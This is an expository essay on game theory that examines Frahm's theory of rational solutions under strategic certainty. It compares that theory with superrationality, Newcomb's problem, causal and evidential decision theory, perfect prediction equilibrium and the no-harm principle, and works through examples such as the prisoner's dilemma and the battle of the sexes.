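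In the win-win game, opposite responses leave only two profiles in $S$, Up/Right and Down/Left, and both give each player 0. Each is a rational solution, since neither player can find anything better in $S$. As the theorem guarantees, the set of rational solutions is essentially unique and every member is efficient in $S$, but Up/Left, which would give both players 1, is not in $S$. Neither Up/Right nor Down/Left is a Nash equilibrium, but player 2 can't improve on Up/Right by switching to Left, because under this rule player 1 would then play Down.

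In the prisoner's dilemma, the rationality of both players excluded opposite responses. Here it excludes nothing, because both rules have a rational solution.

The definition does guarantee each player a minimum, which is the most they can secure with a pure strategy whatever the others do. Player $i$ is free to choose the pure strategy whose worst result is best for them, so that strategy belongs to some available profile, and a rational solution must give player $i$ at least as much as that profile does. In the win-win game, this minimum is 0 for both players, and both get 0.

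Babichenko shows that any solution concept that respects such a minimum and also satisfies strategic equivalence selects only equilibria. Strategic equivalence requires a solution to stay the same when we add to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the others choose. Deny/Deny is not an equilibrium, so a theory that selects it and respects the minimum must violate strategic equivalence.

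Frahm's theory does violate it. Adding 4 to each suspect's payoff whenever the other confesses does not change either suspect's best response. But if the suspects match each other's choices, a suspect who confesses also gets the extra 4, and mutual confession becomes the rational solution.

Babichenko also proves that a solution concept that satisfies strategic equivalence cannot always select a profile as the only solution when that profile is strictly better for everyone than every other. In Hi-Lo, such a concept would have to select only High/High. Suppose we add 2 to each player's payoff whenever the other chooses Low. Low/Low then pays 3 each, which is more than either player gets anywhere else, so the concept would have to select only Low/Low. But strategic equivalence requires the same solution in both games. A theory without strategic equivalence avoids this contradiction, and the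 rule that maximises total payoff does select High/High in the first game and Low/Low in the second. Frahm's theory also drops strategic equivalence, but it still permits (0, 0) in the win-win game until the response rule is fixed.

### Two people who never meet

The battle of the sexes is worse, because here the players' rationality leads to the bad rule. If each goes wherever the other goes, they can meet at either the football match or the concert. Player 1 prefers the concert and player 2 prefers the football, so there is no rational solution. The inference from rationality therefore excludes the pairing under which they always meet and leaves the one under which they never do. Of the outcomes possible under that remaining pairing, both players prefer Down/Left, where each attends their own event alone and gets 1, although either meeting would give both of them at least 2.

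One could also require a rational solution to be efficient among all profiles in the table. In the win-win game, this would leave only Up/Left. In the battle of the sexes, it would leave no solution if the players use pure strategies and responses are one-to-one.

In the 2015 version of the paper, Frahm gives a mixed solution to this game, in which player 1 chooses Up with probability ⅜ and player 2 chooses Left with probability ⅝. This is the profile from the earlier discussion of equal treatment. Each player chooses their own favourite with probability ⅝ and has an expected payoff of 25/16, or about 1.56, which is slightly more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium but less than either player would get at either pure equilibrium. The players fail to coordinate more than half the time.

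These probabilities fit a simple response rule, in which each player chooses their own favourite with the same probability $r$. Both then expect $5r - 4r^2$ in every available profile, so they agree that the best $r$ is ⅝. The rule is one-to-one, and the solution is efficient within it. The rule excludes every profile in which the two are sure to meet.

Other continuous rules besides the equal-probability rule also lead to this exclusion. Suppose player 2's probability of Left varies continuously with player 1's probability of Up. If the rule is one-to-one and covers all probabilities, player 2's probability must either rise from 0 to 1 or fall from 1 to 0 as player 1's increases. If it rises, football for certain and the concert for certain are both available, and the players disagree about which is best. If it falls, neither is available. So under strategic certainty with continuous responses,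 no rational solution of this game is a pure equilibrium.

A coin that both can see would let them do much better. Each player then has four strategies, because a strategy names an event for heads and an event for tails. Consider this pairing:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Football on heads, concert on tails | Football on heads, concert on tails | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Concert on heads, football on tails | Concert on heads, football on tails | 2.5, 2.5 |
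| Always football | Always concert | 0, 0 |
| Always concert | Always football | 1, 1 |

The first two profiles are rational solutions and are efficient among all the outcomes of the game. But this is only one of 24 rules. Under another, each player goes to the event the other doesn't, on both heads and tails, and in the rational solution they again attend separate events and get a payoff of 1 each. Both rules satisfy strategic certainty and permit rational play.

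### Each response rule has its own answer

The theorem establishes uniqueness for a given response rule. In matching pennies there are two rules in pure strategies, and both have rational solutions. Under one, player 2 always shows the same side as player 1, and player 1 wins. Under the other, player 2 always shows the opposite side and wins. Each rule determines what both players get, but player 1 prefers the first rule and player 2 prefers the second.

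Frahm argues that if a two-person zero-sum game has a rational solution, payoffs must be constant on the available set $S$. Let $u$ be player 1's payoff and $s^*$ a rational solution. For every $s$ in $S$, player 1's rationality requires $u(s^*) \ge u(s)$ and player 2's requires $-u(s^*) \ge -u(s)$, so $u(s^*) = u(s)$ and neither player can affect the result by choosing differently. In matching pennies, the constant is 1 under one rule and −1 under the other. Frahm appeals to fairness to select the mixed solution instead, in which both players randomise evenly and expect 0.

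Fairness is an additional premise, because a player who wins every time under one rule has no self-interested reason to want another.

The mixed solution is also hard to combine with one-to-one responses. If player 1 chooses Up with probability $p$ and player 2 chooses Left with probability $q$, player 1 expects $4(p - \tfrac12)(q - \tfrac12)$. Player 1 must be free to choose $p = \tfrac12$, which gives 0, so the constant payoff must be 0. Player 2 must then respond to every other value of $p$ with $q = \tfrac12$, so many strategies of player 1 would have the same response. If a strategy is just a probability, no one-to-one rule makes the even mixture a rational solution.

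We can avoid this by treating strategies as instructions for each signal, as Frahm's final version does. If each player has a private coin, each has two steady strategies (always show the same side) and two coin strategies (let the coin decide). We then pair each steady strategy with one of the other player's coin strategies. Every available profile has an expected payoff of 0, and the rule treats the players alike. However, only one player lets a coin decide in each of these profiles, so the familiar equilibrium in which both do is unavailable.

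The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of strategies. If two players have $k$ strategies each, there are $k!$ pairings. When payoffs are random, each pairing has a rational solution with probability $1/k$, so on average $(k-1)!$ pairings have one. That average is 1 for two strategies, 2 for three and 24 for five. The usual difficulty in larger games is therefore that there are too many possible answers.

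Mixed strategies widen the choice further. Discontinuous rules can make even the football match a rational solution of the battle of the sexes. Under one such rule, player 2 chooses Left for certain when player 1 chooses Up for certain. Otherwise, player 2's probability of Left is player 1's probability of Up plus ½ if player 1's probability is below ½, and minus ½ if it is not. Each probability of Left still occurs exactly once. Player 1's expected payoff never exceeds 2 under this rule, and player 2 can't get more than 3 anywhere in the game, so the football match is best for both.

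A similar rule does the same for the concert. Nobody would expect two people to follow such contrived rules, but strategic certainty only requires that the players foresee each other's responses correctly, however unnatural those responses are.

*No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) uses a quite different model, in which players start from an initial outcome and move one at a time under a principle that restricts their choices. If preferences are strict, each starting point leads to a single outcome, which is Pareto optimal. But a Pareto-optimal starting point leads to itself, so any Pareto-optimal outcome can be the answer. The answer therefore depends on the starting point, as it depends on the response rule in Frahm's theory, and the payoffs don't determine either one.

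### Two strategies against three

Some finite games have no response rule. Suppose player 2 in the battle of the sexes can also stay at home, which gives both players −1 whatever player 1 does. Player 2 always does better by going out, so the new option doesn't change the equilibria. But player 2 now has three strategies and player 1 has two, so one-to-one responses are impossible. The theorem is true of such a game only because the game has no available set for it to apply to. The same is true when one firm can set two prices and another can set three.

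Removing the useless option would restore the balance, but Frahm requires that players be free to choose any of their strategies. We could instead give player 1 a third strategy by distinguishing between wearing a red scarf to the concert and wearing a blue one. The following pairing is then possible:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Football | Home | −1, −1 |
| Concert, red scarf | Concert | 3, 2 |
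| Concert, blue scarf | Football | 1, 1 |

Adding both an option that nobody would use and a choice of scarf makes meeting at the concert, player 1's favourite outcome, a rational solution. In the original game, with pure strategies, the only rational solution kept the two players apart.

Frahm quotes Savage's remark that there is no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state. By this standard, the scarves count as different only because player 2 responds to them differently. Whether player 1 has two strategies or three would thus depend on the response rule, but we could not write down that rule until we knew how many strategies player 1 had.

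Signals don't solve the problem as long as there are finitely many of them. A player with two actions and $m$ signals has $2^m$ strategies, and a player with three actions and $n$ signals has $3^n$. The first number is even and the second is odd, so they are never equal. (Two actions against four can work. If the first player has two signals and the second has one, both have four strategies.)

If mixed strategies are allowed, both players have infinitely many strategies, and one-to-one pairings do exist. Player 1's mixed strategies form a line segment, since one probability describes each of them, while player 2's form a triangle. No one-to-one pairing of a segment with a triangle is continuous, so at some point an arbitrarily small change in player 1's probabilities would come with a jump in player 2's.

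## Can a rational player treat another's choice as depending on their own?

Every response rule in Frahm's model implies that if player 1 had chosen differently, player 2 would have too. The lawyer's clients have reason to believe this, because each can see what the other is about to say and can still change their own answer. But Frahm derives this link between choices from the players' knowledge of each other, without mentioning that they can see each other's choices or revise their own. Whether knowledge alone can create such a link depends on what the players know.

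### Causes, evidence and knowledge

Three claims about the two suspects are easy to confuse. The first is that player 1's denial causes player 2's, as when player 2 overhears the answer and copies it. The second is that player 1's denial is evidence of player 2's, perhaps because the two grew up together and think alike. (A falling barometer is evidence of a storm in this sense, but doesn't cause it.) The third is that player 1 knows what player 2 chooses.

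Player 1 can know player 2's choice without any causal or evidential link between their choices. Suppose player 1 has read player 2's signed confession, which is already on the judge's desk. Player 1 knows player 2's choice, cannot affect it, and can consistently believe that player 2 would have confessed no matter what player 1 did. Certainty also removes the evidential link, because if player 1 gives probability 1 to player 2's confession, that probability remains 1 given either of player 1's own choices, provided player 1 considers both possible.

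Player 1 still has to ask what would happen after each choice. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, points out that deliberation involves reasoning about situations "that the agent knows will never in fact be realized". Such reasoning uses conditional statements, which come in two kinds. Most people accept that if Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did, but few accept that if he hadn't written it, someone else would have. The first statement, an indicative conditional, is about what to believe on learning that Shakespeare was not the author. The second, a counterfactual, is about how things would have gone if he hadn't written the play.

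The same contrast arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 may accept that if they do deny, then denial must have some appeal to people like them, so player 2 has probably denied too. Player 1 may also accept that if they were to deny, player 2's choice would be the same as it would have been anyway. Bonanno (2013), in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, discusses whether deliberation involves the first kind of conditional or the second.

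### Where the proof needs more than knowledge

Suppose each suspect would know whether the other confessed, and would confess either way. The table shows this from player 2's side.

| If player 1 chose | Player 2 would choose | Player 2 would believe player 1 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | Confess | Confess |
| Deny | Confess | Deny |

Player 2 correctly predicts Player 1's choice in both rows and makes the same choice in both. So a player can correctly predict the other's choice in every real and imagined case even when their choices are independent.

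Frahm's strategic certainty excludes this table because it allows player 2 only one conjecture about player 1 for each of player 2's own strategies, and the table requires two for Confess. Under this restriction, player 2's conjectures can be correct in both rows only if player 2 chooses a different strategy in each, so correct foresight requires a one-to-one pairing of the players' strategies. The theorem follows from the assumption, but the assumption already contains the dependence, because player 2's beliefs about player 1 can vary only when player 2's own choice varies.

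Frahm bases this restriction on Savage's theory, in which an act has exactly one consequence in each state, so a player should have one conjecture for each strategy. One could avoid the restriction by counting player 1's choice as part of the state, as Aumann did in 1987. In the working paper of October 2016, Frahm objects that nobody can choose the state of the world, because if everyone could, two players might choose different ones. But each player needs to settle only one detail of the state, their own choice. Player 1's choice is then a fact about the world for player 2, like the condition of Savage's egg, and player 2 can know it without tying it to any strategy.

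The working paper itself loosens the restriction. It lets a player's conjecture depend on the whole profile $s$, and defines a player who knows the others' strategies as one for whom

$$\Psi_i(s) = s \quad \text{for every profile } s,$$

where $\Psi_i(s)$ is the profile that player $i$ believes to hold when $s$ does. The table satisfies this definition, which is why Frahm can allow both of the lawyer's clients to confess whatever the other does. The abstract still states that this kind of knowledge and strategic independence "contradict each other". In the main text Frahm writes more cautiously that players who know each other's strategies typically violate independence. The example supports the cautious version.

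The proof also depends on how we read its arrows. In the case that leads to a contradiction, Frahm argues that if player 1 chooses Deny, player 2 chooses some strategy $y$, and that if player 2 chooses $y$, player 1 chooses Confess. Chaining the two gives the absurd result that player 1 confesses if player 1 denies. The working paper explains such arrows as counterfactuals, but counterfactuals do not chain in this way. In a stock philosophical example, if J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, had been born in Russia, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born in Russia, because the second statement is about an American communist.

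Suppose that both suspects confess independently. If player 1 had denied, player 2 would still have confessed. If player 2 confesses, as in fact happens, player 1 confesses. Both statements are true, but they do not imply that if player 1 had denied, player 1 would have confessed. That conclusion requires a stronger second statement, that if player 1 had denied and player 2 had confessed, player 1 would have confessed, and independence does not imply this.

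If we instead read the arrows as implications that hold in every possible case, they do chain. But then the second arrow means that player 1 confesses in every possible case in which player 2 does, and independence does not imply that either. It follows only if we also assume that player 2 has a single conjecture for Confess and that this conjecture is always right.

In Stalnaker's models, each possible situation specifies what the players do and believe. Certainty is infallible if whatever a player is certain of in a situation is true in that situation, even if the situation never arises. Stalnaker notes that if certainty had to be infallible, players could be certain only of necessary truths and of their own states of mind. They could not be certain that another player was rational unless this was a necessary truth. By the same reasoning, player 1 could be certain that player 2 will confess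 only if player 1's state of mind guaranteed it. Ordinary certainty can be correct without being infallible, so it requires no such guarantee.

Frahm also argues that if we consider player 1 before the decision, we cannot treat player 2's decision as already made. This seems right, but it doesn't make either decision depend on the other. Two strangers in different towns can both be undecided about lunch, and neither would eat anything different if the other changed their mind.

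Even a player who sees the other's choice before responding may have no reason to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but the one whose corn ripens second would have to help first and expects no help in return. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests. The same problem arises if player 2 hears player 1's answer before speaking. Player 2 gets a year less by confessing, whatever player 1 said, so player 1 can expect a confession and does best to confess too. The lawyer's clients avoid this because neither gets to answer last.

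### The argument from symmetry

Even if the suspects cannot observe each other, they may make the same choice because they are alike. Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that rational players in the same position should cooperate, and Lawrence Davis defended a similar argument in 1977. Both suspects are rational and face the same problem. If the problem has one rational answer, both will find it and make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then Deny/Deny and Confess/Confess. Both suspects prefer Deny/Deny, so the rational answer is to deny.

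This argument leaves the same two profiles as the lawyer's matching responses, but it relies on the suspects' likeness instead of observation. It also relies on the principle of rational determinacy, because if a problem had two rational answers, the suspects might choose differently.

Douglas Hofstadter called this way of reasoning superrationality in *Scientific American* in 1983. A superrational player wants to maximize their own payoff, but assumes that all players are superrational and will arrive at the same strategy. The player therefore compares only profiles in which everyone uses the same strategy.

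That strategy may be mixed. In one of Hofstadter's examples, a rich eccentric promises a billion dollars to one of twenty people, provided that exactly one of them sends a telegram. Sending is free, and they cannot communicate. If each sends a telegram with probability $p$, the probability that exactly one arrives is

$$20p(1-p)^{19},$$

which is highest at $p = \tfrac{1}{20}$, where it is about 38 percent. In ordinary game theory, each person does at least as well by sending a telegram whatever the others do. If all twenty act on this, nobody gets anything.

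Superrational players get the best outcome they can when everyone uses the same strategy, but that outcome may not be Pareto efficient. In the battle of the sexes, they use a mixed strategy that gives each an expected payoff of about 1.56, although coordinating on a fair coin toss that both could see would give each 2.5. The reasoning gives no answer in games where the players' positions differ, such as the take-and-give game, though Ghislain Fourny has extended it to them.

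Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied to all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Six friends cooperated and fourteen defected, so the defectors made $43 each and the cooperators $15. If all had cooperated, each would have made $57.

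The argument still has defenders, including Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), who develop a formal version of it in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*.

### Possible outcomes and open choices

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the fallacy of the twins. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he objects that it confuses the outcomes that can result from rational play with the choices open to each player. If two rational players always choose alike, Deny/Confess and Confess/Deny will never happen, but that is a result of how the players choose. A player therefore cannot exclude those outcomes before working out what to choose.

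Two competent students who add the same column of figures will write the same total. If one of them deliberately wrote a different total, we would have reason to doubt that student's competence, but no reason to expect the other to do the same.

Suppose that the rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma is to confess. If player 1 denied instead, player 1 would be acting irrationally. The premise that both players are rational would then be false, so we could not use it to infer that player 2 would deny too. This inference therefore requires that the players would choose alike even if one of them were irrational.

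Hofstadter claimed that the same logic leads both players to the same answer, not that one player's choice causes the other's. A defender of confession can agree, and add that this logic is the dominance argument. Confessing saves a player a year whatever the other does.

Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green examined in the late 1990s what kind of likeness would make a symmetry argument valid. The players must choose alike in every situation that the laws of nature allow, not just in the actual one, and this includes situations in which player 1 makes a choice that player 1 will not actually make. Two suspects who both confess because they read the same advice do not meet this condition, since one of them could have ignored it. Two identical machines with the same input come closer to meeting it.

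Even with the machines, there are two ways to imagine a different output. We can imagine a small fault in one machine, in which case the other's output stays the same, or a different design for both, in which case both outputs change. The first way keeps the past fixed and changes only the choice, while the second changes what produced the choice. A player who reasons in the first way will confess even against a perfect copy.

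### The prisoner's dilemma as Newcomb's problem

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Allan Gibbard and William Harper put this disagreement in terms of two ways of calculating expected utility. Let $a$ be player 1's choice and $b$ player 2's. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of $b$ given $a$:

$$V(a) = \sum_b P(b \mid a)\,u_1(a, b).$$

Causal decision theory, which Gibbard and Harper defend, uses the probability that $b$ would happen if player 1 chose $a$, written $a \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} b$:

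$$U(a) = \sum_b P(a \mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow} b)\,u_1(a, b).$$

If player 1 cannot affect player 2's choice, the probability in the second formula is the same whether player 1 denies or confesses, so confessing is always better by one year.

In the first formula, the probability that player 2 denies can differ with player 1's choice. As with the prisoners in separate cells, denying is better for player 1 if it raises that probability by more than ¼. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will make the same choice with probability $r$, whichever choice that is, then denying is better when $r - (1-r) > \tfrac14$, or $r > \tfrac58$. At $r = 0.9$, player 1 expects 1.4 years in prison after denying and 3.6 after confessing.

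The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains, but people who take only the opaque box usually get the million.

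*Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams 1975) describes the prisoner's dilemma as a symmetric version of Newcomb's problem. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that they are the same problem. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take or leave $1,000, and gets $1 million if and only if the other prisoner leaves their $1,000. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and each prisoner also faces a Newcomb problem with the other prisoner in the predictor's place.

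To make this comparison, Lewis removes the inessential features of Newcomb's story. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. There need not be a predictor, because one could find out what a person will do by watching a replica in the same situation. The easiest replica to find is another person who faces the same decision.

Such a replica can be very unreliable. Let $k$ be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis shows that evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand when the replica's estimated reliability, averaged over the two possible choices, is above

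$$\frac{1+k}{2}.$$

If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. In the prisoner's dilemma with sentences of up to five years, confessing saves a prisoner one year and the other prisoner's denial saves four, so $k = \tfrac14$ and the threshold is the ⅝ found above.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that Lewis's comparison removes the outcomes that make the prisoner's dilemma puzzling. A player who is sure that the other will make the same choice no longer considers being the only one to confess. The objection has force against perfect replicas, but Lewis only needs one player's choice to predict the other's slightly better than chance, which leaves all four outcomes possible.

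Lewis would take the thousand, no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of choosing alike. A prisoner's own choice doesn't affect whether they get the million, so taking the thousand always makes them $1,000 richer. Those who favor leaving the thousand reply that prisoners who leave it usually end up with the million.

In a hypothetical set of records on many pairs of like-minded suspects, those who denied served less time on average. The evidential theorist relies on this average. But among suspects whose partners denied, those who confessed served no time and those who denied served one year. Among suspects whose partners confessed, those who confessed served four years and those who denied served five. Both theorists can accept these figures. They disagree about whether the better average is a reason to deny, or only a sign that suspects who denied tended to have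 partners who also denied. The causal theorist seems right that denying does not give anyone a better partner. However, people who follow the causal theorist's advice to confess can expect to serve longer when their partners are like-minded.

Repetition may explain some of the appeal of cooperation. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) argues that one should take both boxes in a single Newcomb problem but only the opaque box if the problem recurs indefinitely. In a repeated game, a player's choice can affect what the other player does later, so even a causal decision theorist may have reason to cooperate.

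A causal theorist would also deny in a single game if they believed that the other player would then do the same, but is that belief reasonable? Bonanno begins by asking whether followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping acted rationally when some of them gave up their jobs and sold their homes because they expected the Rapture on May 21, 2011. Their actions could make sense given their belief even if the belief was unreasonable. The same distinction applies to a prisoner who denies because they believe the other would respond to their choice, even though the other is in a separate cell and cannot observe it.

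### Cooperation when the other's choice is unknown

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how people's choices change when they learn what the other player has done. They had 80 Princeton undergraduates play a series of games, each game against a different opponent. Several were prisoner's dilemmas, which each participant played in three versions spread through the series. In one version, participants didn't know the opponent's choice. In another, they learned before choosing that the opponent had competed, and in the third, that the opponent had cooperated. If both players cooperated, each got 75 points, and if both competed, each got 30. If only one competed, that player got 85 and the other got 25.

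Shu Li and John Taplin (2002) and Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues (2006) later ran similar experiments. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Experiment | Opponent had competed | Opponent had cooperated | Opponent's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| Li and Taplin | 17 | 34 | 40 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9 | 16 | 34 |

In all three experiments, people cooperated most when they did not know the opponent's choice, although the difference was much smaller in Li and Taplin's. This is surprising because the opponent must have either cooperated or competed. If people chose as they would have after learning which, the last figure in each row would lie between the first two. In the original experiment, about a quarter of the time, a participant competed in both versions of a game where the opponent's choice was known but cooperated in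 the version where it was unknown.

This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, by which someone who would compete after learning the other player's choice, whatever it was, should also compete without knowing it. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility, and they interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem in the same way. Kindness alone is hard to accept as an explanation of their results, since a kind player has at least as much reason to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated as with someone whose choice is unknown.

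The results do not show that the participants were irrational, however, because evidential decision theory can recommend the same pattern. Once participants know the opponent's choice, their own choice provides no further evidence about it, so they should compete. When they don't know it, their own choice may be informative. Suppose a participant considers every rate of cooperation among students equally likely, and counts their own choice as the first observation. The probability that the opponent cooperates is then ⅔ if the participant cooperates and ⅓ if the participant competes. The expected payoffs are

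$$\tfrac23 \cdot 75 + \tfrac13 \cdot 25 \approx 58.3 \quad \text{from cooperating,}$$

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 85 + \tfrac23 \cdot 30 \approx 48.3 \quad \text{from competing.}$$

A causal theorist would answer that competing gains 5 or 10 points whatever the opponent has done, and that one student's choice does not change how many others cooperate. The evidential case also depends on the participant not knowing how common cooperation is. A participant who already knew that 37 percent of students cooperate would learn nothing about the opponent from their own choice, and would do better to compete.

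We also cannot tell from the percentages whether anyone reasoned this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real twins cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but that nothing suggests they follow the symmetry argument. They may cooperate more simply because they like each other more.

The participants who knew their opponent's choice could compete safely, because their opponent had already chosen and could not respond. In Frahm's example, if one of the lawyer's clients switches to confessing, the other no longer denies. Knowing the other's choice gives a self-interested player a reason to cooperate only if that choice would change with their own.

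## Which other models of linked choices give efficient or unique outcomes?

Several other theorists have also dropped the assumption that the other players' strategies stay fixed when one player changes strategy. In some of their models, as in Frahm's, foresight links the players' choices. In others, the link comes from a rule of conduct or from computer programs that read each other's code before they act. In most of these models, both suspects can deny in the prisoner's dilemma, but the results differ more for the battle of the sexes.

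### Foresight when players move in turn

Suppose Peter can send Mary some goods, and Mary then decides whether to pay. If Peter keeps the goods, both get 0. If he sends them and she pays, both get 1. If he sends them and she doesn't pay, she gets 2 and he gets −1. The usual reasoning starts from the last move. Mary would rather have 2 than 1, so she won't pay. Peter foresees this and keeps the goods.

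*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) reaches a different answer. In its model, Mary believes that Peter would have foreseen whatever she did. If she were going to refuse payment, he would have kept the goods, and she would have no decision to make now. Her choice doesn't cause his, which he has already made. She reasons like someone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

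A perfect prediction equilibrium is an outcome that all the players can foresee without any of them having a reason to leave the path to it. To find it, one starts at the first move and applies two principles:

- Cross out an outcome if the player whose turn it is could avoid it by taking another branch in which every remaining outcome is better for that player.
- If every remaining outcome in one branch is better for that player than every remaining outcome elsewhere, the player takes that branch.

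Peter would not send the goods if he foresaw a payoff of −1, because keeping them gives him 0. This rules out that outcome. Sending the goods can then lead only to payment, which gives him 1, so he sends them and Mary pays.

Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome survives in any finite game in which players see all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance and there are no ties. They also prove that this outcome is Pareto efficient among all the game's outcomes.

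The same principles give a stranger result if the two suspects answer in turn, with player 2 hearing player 1's answer. Player 1 never serves more than four years after confessing, so the principles first eliminate the outcome in which player 1 alone denies and serves five. Denying would then guarantee player 1 a one-year sentence, which rules out Confess/Confess and its four years. Confessing can now lead only to freedom, so player 1 confesses. Player 2 hears the confession, denies, and serves five years, although confessing would have meant four.

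This outcome is unique and efficient, as the theorem requires, but it is hard to believe. Being predictable got Mary a trade that she would otherwise have lost, but it does not help player 2, because player 1 has foreseen the denial and taken advantage of it. By the same reasoning, one of Hume's farmers would refuse to help, and the other would help him anyway.

### Foresight when players move at once

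In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) adapts the idea to normal-form games with pure strategies and no ties. Fourny assumes that the players are rational in every possible case, including cases that never arise, and that in each case they all know which profile will result. Fourny calls a profile compatible with both assumptions a perfectly transparent equilibrium.

One finds it by elimination. For each of a player's strategies, look for the worst outcome that still remains. The best of these worst outcomes is what the player can guarantee. Then cross out every profile that gives any player less than their guarantee. With fewer outcomes to fear, the guarantees may rise, so one repeats the procedure until nothing changes. (A strategy with no profiles left drops out of the calculation.)

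In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing guarantees at most four years in prison, so the procedure first eliminates the two outcomes in which a player serves five. Denying now guarantees one year, so it then eliminates Confess/Confess, leaving Deny/Deny as the solution. Superrational players also deny, but this procedure doesn't rely on symmetry. Fourny applies it to the following game.

| Fourny's asymmetric game | Left | Centre | Right |
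|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Down | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Down is better for player 1 than any other strategy, whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best response to Down is Right. Down/Right is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, with payoffs of (5, 6).

In the first round of elimination, Down guarantees player 1 a payoff of 5 and Right guarantees player 2 a payoff of 3. Only Up/Left, Down/Centre and Down/Right give both players at least that much. In the second round, Up/Left is the only remaining profile in its row and column, so Up guarantees player 1 a payoff of 6 and Left guarantees player 2 a payoff of 8. The other two profiles give player 2 less than 8, so only Up/Left remains. Both players do better there than at the Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gives up a dominant strategy, but would not have got 7 by playing Down, because player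 2 would have foreseen Down and avoided Left.

At most one profile can survive. If two did, some player would use different strategies in them. Without ties, those strategies would have different worst outcomes, and the lower one would be below the player's guarantee, so it would be eliminated in the next round. The survivor is also efficient among all the profiles in the table. Any profile better for someone and worse for nobody would pass every test the survivor passed, so it would also survive, contradicting uniqueness.

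The procedure sometimes eliminates every profile. In the battle of the sexes, each player can initially guarantee a payoff of 1, which eliminates Up/Right. The guarantees then rise to 2, which eliminates Down/Left. Only the football match and the concert remain, so player 1 can guarantee 3 by choosing the concert, and player 2 can guarantee 3 by choosing the football. No profile gives both players 3, so the last two are eliminated as well. The bridge game has no solution either. Fourny reports that about 9 million of 12 million three-by-three games had a solution.

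Frahm's answer depends on a complete response rule, whereas Fourny's depends only on the worst response that is still possible. But Fourny's premise is at least as strong as strategic certainty, because it requires each player to predict correctly in every imagined case.

Fourny defends this as a third kind of decision theory. Like Gibbard and Harper's causal theory, it uses counterfactuals, but it lets other people's predictions vary with a choice that doesn't cause them. Dupuy's example of such a link is a pair of entangled particles. If the measurement of one had come out differently, so would the other's, though neither affects the other. The example helps show that the idea is coherent, but it gives a suspect in a separate cell no reason to think that the other suspect's choice works that way. Fourny also points out that players who merely believe in the link will act on it. That may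 describe some honest people, but the theory then explains their behaviour without justifying it.

*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the perfectly transparent equilibrium to games with several moves, some of them hidden. The order of moves matters more in these theories than in ordinary game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both suspects deny if they answer at the same time, but if they answer in turn, one goes free and the other serves five years.

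### Players who may not harm each other

In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, the economists Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Mehmet Ismail let players revise their choices but restrict where they may stop. The players start from a strategy profile, called the reference point, and take turns. On each turn, a player can move to another strategy, stay or pass. Staying proposes the current profile and makes it the new reference point. If another player then stays too, that profile is the outcome. If everyone passes in succession, the reference point is the outcome. A limit on repeated moves ensures that the game ends.

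Under the no-harm principle, a player may not stay at a profile that gives any other player less than the reference point does. Apart from this constraint, players pursue their own payoffs and look ahead to the end of the game.

Suppose the suspects start from Confess/Confess and player 1 switches to denying. Player 2 would like to stay there and go free, but the principle forbids it because player 1 would then serve five years instead of four. Player 2 can also switch to denying. The principle then forbids either suspect from profiting by confessing alone, so both stay at Deny/Deny. But if they start from an outcome in which only one confesses, that outcome stands, because no other outcome is better for the one who goes free.

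A solution always exists because the game is finite and the players can work backwards from its end. Without ties, this leads to only one outcome for each starting point and order of turns. That outcome is efficient because the players can keep moving. If they were about to settle on a profile when another was better for everyone, one of them could refuse and start moving towards the better one. Under the no-harm principle, nobody could then settle along the way on a profile that was worse for the player who refused.

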